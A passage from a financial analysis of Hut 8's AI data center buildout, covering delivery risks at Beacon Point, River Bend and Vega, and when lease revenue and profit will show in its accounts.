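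Those earlier sites were mainly for mining, and an AI building has far more cooling and backup equipment to test. Genoot also argued that customers' contracts and lenders' money are how to measure an infrastructure company's capability. They show that well-informed companies expect Hut 8 to deliver, but Hut 8 secured both before it had finished an AI hall. River Bend will be a much better test, and its first hall is due about three months before Beacon Point's.

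Hut 8's AI data center at Vega is also due in the second quarter of 2027. Specialists who can test large electrical systems are scarce, and three projects may need them within a few months of one another.

Revenue could fall before the rent begins. Glennan credited Vega with part of the growth in mining, and secwatch.observer reports that Hut 8 has given notice to remove about 200 MW of mining machines from that site. Unless American Bitcoin quickly moves the machines elsewhere, the group will mine fewer coins in early 2027.

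### When the rent will show in the accounts

A landlord normally starts recording rent when it makes the space available to the tenant. If Hut 8 delivers Beacon Point's first hall on time, the rent will first appear in its results for the third quarter of 2027, probably published in early November. The hall would add about $27 million to that quarter's revenue if delivered on 1 July, but almost nothing if delivered in the last days of September.

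The tenant would pay about $22 million in cash for the hall's first full quarter. Hut 8 would record $5 million more than that in revenue because accounting rules spread the rising rent evenly over the term.

River Bend and Vega should start generating revenue before Beacon Point, so a jump in data center revenue in the second quarter of 2027 would not come from Beacon Point. Once all six halls in Beacon Point's first building are open, they will add about $164 million a quarter to revenue, more than twice Hut 8's total revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

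Profit will take longer. Interest on the Beacon Point notes is about $65 million a quarter, however many halls are open. If the building costs $3.5 billion and depreciates over 20 years, each open hall would contribute about $20 million a quarter after depreciation. The building would need four open halls to cover its interest, or perhaps three if Hut 8 could still add some of the interest to the cost of the unfinished halls.
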